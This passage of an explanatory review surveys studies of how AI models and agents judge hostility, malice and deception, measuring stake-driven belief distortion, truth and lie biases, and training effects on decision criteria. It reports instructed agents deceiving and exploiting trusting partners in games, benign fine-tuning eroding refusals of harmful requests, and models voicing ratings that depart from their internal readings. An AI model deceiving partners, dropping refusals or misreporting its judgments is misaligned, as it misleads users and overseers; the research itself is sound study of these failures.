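Stated confidence sometimes shifts when only the stakes change. Suppose a code reviewer thinks a patch (a proposed change to a program) has a 20% chance of failing, and then learns that approving a bad patch is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one. The threshold for rejecting a patch falls from 50% to 9%, so the reviewer should now reject the patch. But its chance of failure is still 20%, because nothing about the patch has changed.

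Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested four AI code reviewers this way. They used 720 patches, two for each of 360 programming problems, one that had passed an automated test and one that had failed it. In the main comparison, each reviewer judged 400 patches under equal penalties and again under 10:1 penalties. The prompts differed only in the penalties and the threshold that followed from them. In the table, "loss" is the average penalty per problem under the 10:1 rule, and rejecting every patch would give a loss of 1.

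| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Grok-4.3 | Mistral-medium-3.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of change in stated probability (points) | 14.8 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 15.3 |
| Average change with its sign, smaller controlled set (points) | −6.8 | +0.1 | −7.9 | −9.6 |
| Repeat test: change when costs differ (points) | 17.4 | 9.0 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Repeat test: change when the prompt is identical (points) | 15.4 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 10.5 |
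| Loss from the reviewer's own decisions | 2.55 | 1.37 | 2.48 | 3.74 |
| Loss from applying the rule to its 10:1 probabilities | 2.40 | 1.24 | 2.44 | 3.53 |
| Loss from applying the rule to its equal-cost probabilities | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.08 |

The stated probabilities changed by 13.6 to 16.9 points on average, but not in a consistent direction. Three reviewers tended to lower their estimates, while Grok's average stayed almost the same because its increases and decreases cancelled out. A flat average, such as the steady confidence in the abstention study, can therefore include large changes in single cases.

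Much of the change in the answers was noise, since they also differed by 5 to 15 points when Kudum and colleagues sent the same prompt twice. Changing the stakes moved the answers clearly more than repeating the prompt did for Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5, but the result for DeepSeek was inconclusive.

The effect on decisions was large. GPT-5.5's loss of 3.74 means that it approved at least 27% of the failing patches, even though its instructions were to reject any patch with a 9% chance of failure. Its decisions matched the rule on 97% of calls, given the probability it stated in the same answer, but many of those probabilities were too low. Judged by its decisions alone, GPT-5.5 would appear to have ignored the rule.

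To isolate this problem, Kudum and colleagues applied the 9% threshold in code to the probabilities from each prompt. The equal-cost probabilities gave a lower loss for all four reviewers, so showing the high costs had made the estimates worse for this purpose. (The equal-cost probabilities weren't much use for approving patches either. They led to the rejection of nearly 98% or more, and so to losses close to 1.)

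The cause of the low estimates is uncertain. A reviewer might decide to approve a patch and then state a probability that fits, or the number in the prompt might influence its estimate. Mistral often copied the number. When a second model had raised no warning, Mistral stated exactly the 10:1 threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 answers, compared with none of 80 when the prompt did not contain that value. The costs and the threshold always changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

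In a test of hostility judgments, changing the payoffs can change the probability an agent assigns to someone being hostile, as well as how much evidence it requires before judging them hostile. A change in the stated probability when only the payoffs have changed is called belief distortion. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, measured it separately from decisions that contradict the stated belief.

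One of their cases concerns a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so a model should offer support if the probability of dropout is above about 9%. Suppose a model estimates 30% when the prompt mentions no costs, then withholds support once the costs are included. That decision is consistent with the model's estimate if the estimate has fallen to 5%, but contradicts it if the estimate is still 30%.

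To get a stable starting point, Yamin and colleagues asked for each probability five times without costs and averaged the answers. They then opened a fresh conversation containing the same evidence and the costs, and asked for a probability and a decision. Because a model's answers vary anyway, they calculated the average difference that noise alone would produce:

noise floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

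Here σ_C is the standard deviation of the probabilities a model gives when it sees the same decision prompt repeatedly, and σ_A is the same quantity for the prompt without costs. They removed the floor by subtracting squares:

excess distortion = √(observed difference² − noise floor²)

If both standard deviations are 10 points, the floor is about 9 points, and an observed difference of 20 points leaves an excess of 18 points. The same subtraction on the code reviewers' repeat test gives 8 points for DeepSeek, 7 for Grok, 10 for Mistral and 11 for GPT-5.5. These are well below the headline figures but still large enough to move many estimates across a 9% threshold.

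Yamin and colleagues tested six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on cases from 20 datasets. When the models gave short answers, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted its own stated probability, and the excess distortion was 16 to 24 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut contradictions to 5–8% of decisions in three of the larger models.

They then trained each model on its own original probabilities and the decisions they implied. Training on short answers reduced the excess distortion to between 2 and 12 points. Training on worked calculations reduced contradictions to below 2% in three models when the payoffs were described in ways similar to those in training. Contradictory decisions were more common when the descriptions were unfamiliar, and the belief distortion doubled or tripled on unfamiliar subjects. A developer who trains an agent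 on loans and hospital patients should therefore check again that its beliefs stay stable when it judges other agents.

This training aims for consistency rather than accuracy, so an agent that began by overestimating hostility would learn to keep overestimating it whatever the stakes, and to act accordingly. Its slope should get closer to 1, but its intercept could remain negative.

### Why temperature is no substitute

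Writing good instructions about the stakes takes effort, so a tester might hope to move the criterion with a simpler control, such as sampling temperature. Temperature determines how randomly a model picks its next token, and lowering it makes the model pick the most likely token more often.

For a one-word verdict, raising the temperature should make the agent less consistent without changing how much evidence it requires. Suppose the log odds of answering "hostile" are a(x − τ) at a temperature of 1, as in the psychometric function. At temperature T they become (a/T)(x − τ), which changes the slope but not the crossing point τ. As the temperature rises, the measured d' falls and c shrinks towards zero, unless τ lies at the midpoint between the curves, where c is already zero.

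With longer answers, the temperature can also change the answer itself. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Jon-Paul Cacioli asked three models 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for 168,000 trials in all. He treated a correct answer as the signal and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the evidence. If temperature worked like a payoff, it would shift the criterion and leave the area under the ROC curve (AUC) unchanged. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher average log-probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

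AUC rose by between 0.07 and 0.15 from the lowest temperature to the highest, and the criterion rose from as low as −2.9 to as high as −1.4. A negative criterion here means a readiness to count answers as correct, so the models became more cautious. They also gave fewer correct answers, and one model's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 59% to 34%. The higher AUC came from a wider spread of log-probabilities, not from greater knowledge.

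Cacioli's system prompt telling models to be cautious made two of them refuse 8–11% of questions and lowered their sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25, while the criterion barely moved. Describing the consequences of each error, as Servajean and Servajean did, seems a better way to shift the criterion, at least in stronger models.

### Testing an agent with payoffs

None of these experiments asked a model to judge whether another agent meant harm in an ordinary interaction. A developer would therefore have to run the test on messages of the relevant kind:

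1. Ask for the probability that each message is hostile. State the base rate, but don't mention costs or ask for a decision. Repeat the question several times and average the answers.
2. Open a fresh conversation with the same message and base rate, add the costs, and ask for a verdict. Make misses the worse error in some conditions and false alarms in others, and include a condition with equal costs.
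3. In another set of fresh conversations, ask for a probability as well as a verdict under each set of costs. Don't pool these verdicts with those from step 2, because the extra question may affect them.
4. Repeat identical prompts from every step, with the sampling settings unchanged, to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

The verdicts from step 2 give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each set of stakes. These rates give the slope and intercept, and enough points on the ROC curve to calculate d_a. If d' changes between conditions, plotting c × d' against ln(β) is better because it uses each condition's own sensitivity. Comparing the probabilities from steps 1 and 3, after allowing for the noise from step 4, gives the belief distortion.

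Hit and false-alarm rates are easier to measure when the stakes are moderately unequal than when they are extremely so. At a ratio of 10:1, Agent A's hit rate at its optimal criterion is about 99%, and a few misses would change the estimate of c considerably. Ratios of 3:1 and 1:3 put its optimal c at −0.72 and +0.72, where the rates are less extreme. With 200 hostile and 200 harmless messages in each of three conditions, the standard errors for an agent like A that responded fully to the stakes would be about 0.08 for the slope and 0.04 for the intercept, which is precise enough to tell Agent P from Agent Q.

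## How language models read malice, deceit and defection

The methods described so far could detect a bias towards seeing hostility, but it isn't clear that current language models have one. In a study of motives, models saw less malice than people did. In tests of lie detection, they often leaned towards answering "truthful", though a different prompt could reverse this. In Payne's simulated crises, however, models mistook accidents for aggression.

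### A whistleblower's motives

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave the open model Gemma 4 12B a story about two doctors. Dr Schmitt bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. Dr Bauer finds out and either keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. The model rated 12 statements about Bauer's motives on a scale of 1 to 6, three each about duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. Wu and Shi compared its ratings with those of 867 people from earlier research.

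The model rated intent to harm lower than people did in all four versions, by 0.47 to 0.97 points. When Bauer reported the fraud, the model also rated self-interest lower, by 0.87 to 1.24 points, and concern for others higher, by 0.87 to 1.16. But when Bauer kept quiet, it also rated duty and concern for others lower than people did. Like people, it rated intent to harm highest when Bauer went to the newspaper.

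Nine other models showed a similar pattern. When Bauer reported the fraud, four Claude models rated intent to harm 0.08 to 1.71 points lower than people did, and five other models rated it 0.69 to 2.35 points lower.

A model might give low ratings because it detects little malice. Or it might detect malice but not report it, perhaps because post-training taught it not to accuse whistleblowers. Ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Wu and Shi also examined Gemma's internal activations.

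### Comparing internal and expressed readings

They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect what it represents. They wrote short accounts of 70 everyday events, such as someone reporting another person to a coach or a landlord. Each event had four versions that differed only in the sentence stating why the person acted. They trained one probe per motive to recognise the accounts that stated that motive. Because every action appeared with all four motives, a probe couldn't succeed by associating certain actions with malice.

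For each statement about Bauer, Wu and Shi took two measurements at the point where the model was about to answer. The probe gave a score, S. The model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 6 gave an expected rating, R, which is the sum of each digit times its probability. They then put both on a common scale:

internal reading = (S − S₀)/(S₁ − S₀)

expressed reading = (R − R₀)/(R₁ − R₀)

S₁ and R₁ are the averages for texts that state the motive outright. S₀ and R₀ are the averages for texts that state its opposite (duty for intent to harm, self-interest for concern for others). Suppose the model's average rating of intent to harm was 1.5 for the texts about duty and 4.0 for those about malice. A rating of 2.0 for Bauer would then give an expressed reading of 0.2, a fifth of the way from duty to malice. If the model detected malice but suppressed this in its rating, the expressed reading would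 be lower than the internal one.

| | Told the clinic: internal | Told the clinic: expressed | Told the authorities: internal | Told the authorities: expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

Both readings of intent to harm were close to zero, so the model's low ratings matched a weak internal signal. But its ratings of the benevolent motives, duty and concern for others, were well above its internal readings, which suggests that it added some of the benevolence when it answered.

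The probe could detect malice when the story contained it. When the story stated that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt, the internal reading of malice rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence giving Bauer a reason for resentment raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the expressed rating by 0.20. The probe for self-interest was less reliable. A sentence about Bauer and Schmitt competing for a position raised the expressed rating of self-interest by 0.50 but the internal reading by only 0.03.

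The evidence against suppression is weaker than the evidence for added virtue. When Bauer told the clinic, the expressed reading of intent to harm was 0.12 below the internal one (95% interval −0.12 to 0.06). Wu and Shi calculated this interval by resampling the 70 events, and concluded that there was no clear difference because the interval includes zero. But the estimate lies at the edge of the interval, which suggests that the resampling pushed the difference towards zero. Another standard method allows for this by reflecting the interval around the estimate. It would give −0.30 to −0.12, which excludes zero. The result for the authorities has the same problem.

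Some suppression is therefore still possible. The texts at the two ends of the scale differed by roughly 2.5 rating points, so a gap of 0.12 to 0.15 would amount to 0.3 to 0.4 points. That could explain part of the shortfall from human ratings.

### Malice on request

Wu and Shi also asked the model to explain a similar case in its own words. An insurance employee named Stephan learns that colleagues have misled customers. The model completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". In earlier research, 201 people had explained the same case. Depending on what Stephan did, 8.5% to 16.3% of people named a harmful motive, such as revenge or embarrassing the colleagues. Such a motive appeared in 0–1% of the model's answers.

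That share rose to 55–93% when an added sentence gave Stephan a grudge. A sentence of similar length about moving an armchair left it at 0–7%, so the extra text alone did not cause the rise.

The human participants didn't know about the grudge, so we don't know whether 55–93% is too high. A model that rarely suspects malice when a story gives no hint of it might still overreact to a hint. This matters for AI agents because their records may include old disputes with the agents they are judging.

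Wu and Shi also steered the model just before it answered, using the difference between its average activations for texts about malice and texts about duty. Adding 0.88 times that difference raised the average rating of intent to harm to the human level. It also brought the rating of self-interest close to the human level, but pushed the rating of concern for others further above it. Steering away from duty barely changed the rating of duty until the steering reached about 0.8 times the full difference, when the rating began to fall steeply.

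Steering shows that these activations can influence the ratings, but not whether the model originally misread the evidence or required too much of it, since either fault would produce the same answers. The probe has a similar limitation because it reads the activations just before the answer, when the model may already have combined the evidence with its expectations about whistleblowers.

The study also doesn't define Bauer's true motive, so we can't calculate d' or c. If people are too cynical about whistleblowers, the model's lower ratings may be the better ones. The prompt told the model to answer as a particular member of the public would, so its ratings may partly be predictions about people. Wu and Shi could examine the activations of only one model family. Both stories were about reporting misconduct at work, and a model might judge a rival that withholds information from an agent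 less charitably than a doctor who reports fraud.

### Truth bias and lie bias

Lie detection is the closest well-studied task in which the true answer is known. A lie need not be hostile, but the judge still has to infer a hidden intention from someone's words. A truth bias is a tendency to answer "truthful" regardless of the evidence, and a lie bias is the opposite tendency. If we treat "deceptive" as the signal, a truth bias gives a positive c and a lie bias gives a negative one.

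Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, asked four language models to judge whether 700 statements were truthful, giving them a summary of one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, the models also received passages from works on that theory. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, and the passages made almost no difference. The share of statements judged truthful ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%, depending on the theory.

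Judgments were most suspicious with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details others could check, and most trusting with truth-default theory, which holds that most communication is honest and that people normally believe it. The table includes two of the other theories. Its d' and c values are calculated from the published accuracy on lies and on truths. The values for hotel reviews and cheating interviews use only the runs without the extra passages.

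| | Verifiability approach | Details and complications | Interpersonal deception theory | Truth-default theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged truthful | 32.2% | 46.9% | 58.9% | 88.1% |
| Accuracy | 55.2% | 58.8% | 50.9% | 57.9% |
| All statements: d' | 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| All statements: c | −0.53 | −0.13 | +0.23 | +1.17 |
| Hotel reviews: d' | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Hotel reviews: c | +0.2 | 0.0 | +1.7 | +2.3 |
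| Cheating interviews: d' | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cheating interviews: c | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.6 | +1.0 |

Accuracy is misleading here because about 59% of the statements were true, so a judge that always answered "truthful" would have beaten all seven theories. Truth-default theory had the second-highest accuracy, 57.9%, because of this base rate, even though its d' was only 0.07.

The d' values for all statements are misleading too. Under interpersonal deception theory, the models called 1% of the genuine hotel reviews deceptive, but 75% of the honest interviews about cheating in a trivia game. Most of the interviews were honest, so pooling them with the reviews raised the overall false-alarm rate and hid the models' ability to spot fake reviews. Pooling answers to two differently worded questions causes the same problem.

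Within each type of text, the theories changed the criterion (c) far more than the sensitivity (d'). On hotel reviews, d' stayed between about 0.9 and 1.3 under all seven theories, while c ranged from 0.0 to +2.3. On the cheating interviews, no theory gave the models any clear ability to detect lies, though only 18 of the 112 interviews contained one. Markowitz and Levine conclude that when the models lacked useful evidence, a theory gave them a rule for deciding. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts had a similar effect on refusals.

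Low sensitivity in these tests may come from the texts as much as from the models. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 automated classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when lies and truths were equally common. An unbiased judge with that accuracy has a d' of about 1.3. Large language models did no better than older methods. Many labels were also doubtful, since only 12% of the 289 reports reviewed used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

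### Reversing the bias with a prompt

Instructing a model to reason before answering can turn a truth bias into a lie bias. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for a claim and recorded whether they believed it. An argument that camels store water in their humps counts as deceptive if the writer thinks they store fat there, and as honest if the writer believes the argument. The label depends on the writer's belief rather than the facts, much as a judgment of hostility concerns intent rather than damage.

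The table compares answers to a detailed prompt with and without an instruction to reason first. It covers these arguments and an older collection of honest and dishonest opinions. Both d' and c are again calculated from the published rates.

| | Direct answer: d' | Direct answer: c | After reasoning: d' | After reasoning: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, opinions | 1.17 | +0.82 | 0.90 | +0.27 |
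| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 1.02 | +1.08 | 0.80 | −0.36 |
| Mistral-7B, opinions | 1.31 | +0.64 | 0.54 | −1.85 |
| Mistral-7B, arguments | −0.22 | +1.19 | −0.23 | −1.18 |

(For Llama and Mistral, the published figures for this prompt are identical to those for another one, so one set may be a copying error. Both prompts have a version with reasoning, so the comparison would be a matched one in either case.)

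Mistral's results on the arguments are the clearest. It could not tell honest arguments from deceptive ones under either prompt (a d' of −0.2 on about 150 texts is indistinguishable from zero), but it called 14% of honest arguments deceptive under one prompt and 90% under the other. A developer who saw only the 90% figure might think the model had a fixed tendency to suspect others.

On the opinions, reasoning lowered both the criterion and sensitivity in all three models. The instruction to reason also made four Qwen models more likely to approve actions in Dong and colleagues' tool-use test. It may therefore make models more likely to give whichever answer they would otherwise avoid, but two kinds of task are not enough to establish that.

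The reversal may not apply to stronger models. Velutharambath and colleagues found a truth bias in GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B under every type of prompt, with or without reasoning. Even those models are now old, so developers should test their own.

When Mistral wrongly called an honest text deceptive, its most common explanation was that the text misrepresented facts or science. This suggests that an agent might raise false alarms by accusing a colleague of lying when the colleague had made a mistake.

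*WOLF* (2025) tests more directly how agents judge one another. In 100 games of Werewolf between language-model agents, the players flagged werewolves as deceptive about 60% of the time and villagers 48–50% of the time. If every werewolf is counted as deceptive and every villager as honest, d' is about 0.3 and c about −0.1, so the players were poor at telling the two apart and had little bias.

But a player's role is a poor guide to whether each statement was deceptive. Speakers labelled 69% of all statements deceptive, and villagers often admitted to hedging or leaving things out, so many of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. Secrecy also attracted suspicion. Average suspicion of the Seer, a role on the villagers' side that holds hidden information, was 57% before the Seer revealed it and 49% afterwards, compared with 53% for werewolves.

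### Retaliation without a verdict

Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that messages helped agents in the noisy prisoner's dilemma recover when out-of-step retaliation had left them stuck in mutual defection. Among agents with no special instructions about honesty, the probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection was 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. In one game, both players defected in rounds 16 and 17. One sent a message saying it was defecting in that round but hoped they could both cooperate afterwards, and both cooperated in round 18.

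These agents retaliated, but the experiment did not ask them whether their partners meant harm. Defection is weak evidence of such a judgment. In this game, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates. In a single round, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), so the advantage of defecting is:

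5p + (1 − p) − 3p = 1 + p

The advantage of defecting is greatest when the partner is certain to cooperate, so an agent may defect because it trusts its partner and wants to exploit that. Further rounds give it a reason to cooperate, but it could still defect to punish a move it regards as accidental and so discourage carelessness. It could also expect retaliation for its own last defection without thinking its partner hostile. Conversely, an agent that considers its partner hostile might cooperate to de-escalate.

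Two details of the prompt make these games harder to interpret. The agents were told that unintended moves happened occasionally but not that the rate was 10%, so they couldn't calculate how likely a defection was to be an accident. The record of earlier rounds also used the word "chose" for every move, even those that chance had flipped, so an agent that took an accident for a deliberate attack may have been following the wording.

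Messages might have helped by persuading an agent that an earlier defection was harmless, or by letting it know what its partner would do next. How reliable a promise is also depends on who makes it. Agents with no special instructions broke 1% of their promises to cooperate, while agents told to deceive broke 84%. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, a lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.1 points a round when agents could exchange messages and 3.8 when they could not. Making agents more trusting would help them recover from accidents, but it could also make them easier to exploit.

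*SODE* (2026) compares how often an agent cooperates with generous and with extortionate partners, and measures how far its cooperation drops after a betrayal. An agent that copied its partner's last move would do well on both measures without forming any view of the partner's intent.

Evidence from model activations also supports treating judgment and action separately. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) simulated a town of 25 agents in two groups and gave some of them beliefs such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B". They found separate directions in the model's activations for physical or material threat, for threats to values, and for hostile behaviour. Steering along the hostility direction raised the responses' average hostility from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, while steering along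 directions derived from the threat beliefs had much smaller effects.

This suggests that a model can become more hostile without first perceiving more threat. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Abdurahman and colleagues warn that steering can impair a model's understanding of the situation, which may have weakened the effect of the threat directions. Their experiment also couldn't test whether agents would read the other group as hostile, because they supplied the agents' beliefs about that group.

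### The experiment nobody seems to have run

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have had AI agents judge other agents whose true intent the researchers knew, while varying both the strength of the evidence and the consequences of error. Separate studies have covered each part. *WOLF* used agents with known roles, Dong and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence about tools, and Smolin and Wilder varied the stated consequences of error in Werewolf. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) used language models to score people's answers to the questionnaire, which Combs and colleagues developed, but did not measure how the models themselves judge intent. The field moves quickly, so a new search would be useful before starting such a study.

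The noisy game with scripted partners would have all three parts if stated costs were added. Its record of earlier rounds would also have to describe moves without implying that players chose them.

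## What training does to sensitivity and criterion

If an agent's judgments are acceptable in testing but it accuses others more often after further training for an unrelated purpose, its developer needs to know what changed. The most informative comparisons of models before and after training concern tools, the authorship of texts and accidents with a robot arm, rather than hostility. They show that training can move a model's criterion, inflate its estimates of danger, or stop its answers from following evidence that it still represents.

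### Moving the criterion alone

Dong and colleagues showed that training can move a model's criterion with little apparent effect on its sensitivity. They used half of FLIPACT, their test of whether using a tool would be wise, to find a direction in each model's activations that separated the questions it answered "Yes" from those it answered "No". Adding this direction while the model ran made it readier to approve. They then trained an unsteered copy of the model to give the same answers as the steered one, a method they call criterion distillation. The training minimised this loss over the questions q:

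loss = Σ KL(p_T(· | q) ‖ p_S(· | q))

Here p_T is the set of probabilities that the steered model, or teacher, gives to every possible next token, and p_S is the same for the copy, or student. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the two sets match and grows as they differ. If the teacher gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the question adds 0.58 to the loss. The formula doesn't include the correct answers, so it doesn't reward the student for judging tools more accurately.

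Pairs of questions about the same tool, one where using it is wise and one where it isn't, show what the student learns. Let ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ be the model's log-odds of answering "Yes" to the first and second question. The difference ℓ₊ − ℓ₋ reflects sensitivity, and the sum ℓ₊ + ℓ₋ reflects readiness to approve. A model with log-odds of −1 and −3 answers "No" to both. Adding 2 to each gives +1 and −1, so both answers are now right, although the difference is still 2. The students reproduced 88–104% of their teachers' change in the sum.

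The table shows the results on the other half of the test. A lower crossing point, τ, means the model is readier to approve.

| | Slope: before | Slope: after | τ: before | τ: after | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 | 65% | 70% |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 | 59% | 61% |
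| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 | 59% | 62% |

The shift in τ was more than twice its standard error in three models and just under twice in gemma-3-12b. Training moved Qwen3-8B too far toward answering "Yes". Before training, it answered "No" to both questions in 189 matched pairs. After training, it answered both correctly in 50 of those pairs but answered "Yes" to both in 98.

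None of the slopes changed significantly, but this is weak evidence that they stayed the same, because a noisy measurement can hide a real change. Dong and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out changes larger than a set limit. They ruled out changes larger than 0.12 in Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but the test was inconclusive for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. Mistral's slope fell by 0.17, with a standard error of 0.10, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no loss to a loss of more than half.

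As a control, Dong and colleagues trained other students to imitate teachers steered with random vectors of the same length as the real ones. These students' τ moved at most a fifth as far. This control was weak, because the random vectors changed the teachers' log-odds 8 to 40 times less than the real ones did. Dong and colleagues then strengthened eight random vectors until they disturbed the answers as much as the real ones. Four left τ roughly unchanged, and the other four made the model give the same answer to almost every question. None moved the criterion towards approval while preserving sensitivity.

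The shift carried over to six other benchmarks, which covered calling tools, asking for missing information and planning. The criterion c moved towards acting by 0.04 to 1.97 in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that could be scored. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the criterion, stayed within 0.02 of its original value on the five benchmarks where it could be calculated.

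One of these results shows why the AUC is worth calculating. On a benchmark about whether to ask for more information, Qwen3-8B's AUC fell slightly even though its d' rose by 0.72, an increase that would normally suggest a large gain in ability. The straightened ROC curve had a slope of 1.42, so the evidence curves had unequal widths. By the formula for unequal widths, a criterion shift of −1.99 should raise d' by 0.69 with no change in ability, which accounts for nearly all of the observed increase.

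### A preference for "Yes", and skills that stay put

Most of the shift on FLIPACT itself came from a preference for the word "Yes". After training, Qwen3-8B approved 30 percentage points more actions under the normal wording and 11 points fewer under reversed wordings, where "No" means approval. About 9 points of the 30-point increase therefore came from a greater readiness to approve, and about 20 came from answer preference. In gemma-3-12b, answer preference accounted for the whole shift.

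To test whether the original students had learned more than a preference for "Yes", Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and gemma-3-12b to imitate a teacher that only favoured "Yes". On benchmarks with yes-or-no answers, these new students shifted at least as far as the original ones. On the two benchmarks without a "Yes" answer, the original students shifted further, so they had learned more than that preference. But the "Yes" training also shifted Qwen3-8B on those two benchmarks, about half as far as the original training did on one and three quarters as far on the other.

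Dong and colleagues suggest that other training on binary answers or rewards may have the same effect on when a model acts, though they have not tested this. If they are right, an agent could become more ready to accuse others after training that included no mention of them. A developer could check by asking the agent both "Is this hostile?" and "Is this harmless?" before and after such training.

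Rewards can have a similar effect. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, reports an experiment that varied the rewards for answering and abstaining while keeping the training data the same. Every trained version answered more often than the original. The paper attributes this to a general drop in abstention rather than a better ability to tell which questions had answers.

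Training on correct answers improved the models much more than distillation did. It raised the slopes by about 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, and brought τ close to zero. In these experiments, however, the new skill did not carry over to unfamiliar tasks, although a new bias did. On other benchmarks, d' rose in some models and fell in others, and training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size.

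### Answers that stop following the evidence

Training can also make a model's answers worse even when the information it needs is still available inside it. In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock compared six open base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. "AI" is the signal here, so a negative c means a model leans toward saying "AI", and the sign needs no conversion.

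Laubrock calculated d' from the log-odds of the two answers instead of the answers themselves:

d' = √2 × z(AUC)

This was necessary because many models hardly varied their answers. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so its hit and false-alarm rates provided little information.

Post-training lowered d' by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Average d' fell in all six model families, though only slightly in two. The decline averaged 0.29 across three wordings of the prompt, but d' fell under all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. Probes separated the two kinds of text well in every model, with a median d' of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper articles and 3.70 for the textbook summaries.

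Qwen3-8B did worse than chance on the newspaper articles, and post-training lowered its d' further, from −0.36 to −1.01. This means it usually judged the human articles to be more AI-like than the AI ones. No single criterion can produce this result, because moving a criterion changes how many texts the model labels "AI" but not which texts it judges to be more AI-like.

A misplaced criterion is the obvious explanation when a model's internal scores seem to separate two kinds of case better than its answers do. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "Yes" on every trial, yet its log-odds separated the two kinds of case with an AUC of 0.89. A higher threshold for "Yes" would have recovered much of that ability. The paper also reports an inversion that changing the threshold could not fix. When the answers were the arbitrary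 letters A and B, a larger model's log-odds had an AUC of 0.03, which means they ranked the cases in almost exactly the wrong order.

The probes show only that useful evidence reached the models and that the models used it poorly when answering. They don't show that the models had ever understood what AI writing looks like, since simple word counts separated Laubrock's texts about as well as the probes did. On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI, although the AI messages in that collection relied more on verbs than the human ones did.

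Three of the families had published checkpoints from each stage of post-training. The decline usually came at the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage and then hardly changed. But on the chats, one version of OLMo 3 declined only during preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

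Preference training can also help. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model noticed concepts that researchers had injected into its activations. Its hit rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false-alarm rate after supervised fine-tuning, but 9.8 points above it after preference training. When the fine-tuned checkpoint was instead trained on reversed preferences, the hit rate was 21.8 points below the false-alarm rate. If the evidence curves have equal width, a change of criterion alone could not move the hit rate from below the false-alarm rate to above it. Testing an agent after each training stage can therefore identify which stage made its judgments worse.

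### Where the readout changed

To find where post-training had changed the models, Laubrock copied internal states from one checkpoint into another while both processed the same prompt. Halfway through Apertus's layers, replacing the fine-tuned model's states for the text with the base model's left its d' near zero, at −0.11. Replacing its states for the question after the text raised its d' to 0.41, almost the base model's 0.43. By that depth, the difference between the checkpoints lay in how they used the text to answer the question. In Apertus's lower layers, the states for the text also carried part of the difference, so training had also changed, to some extent, how the model represented the text.

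A similar pattern appears when harmless training weakens refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained 138 versions of eight chat models on ordinary data such as general instructions and arithmetic problems. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points in 84 of these versions. Without retraining, probes from the original models still separated harmful from harmless requests at the end of the request.

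Just before the answer began, however, the separation between harmful and harmless requests in the weakened models had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which had stayed where they were. The probes still ranked almost all the requests correctly, so a new threshold would have separated them.

### The same training can repair or mislead

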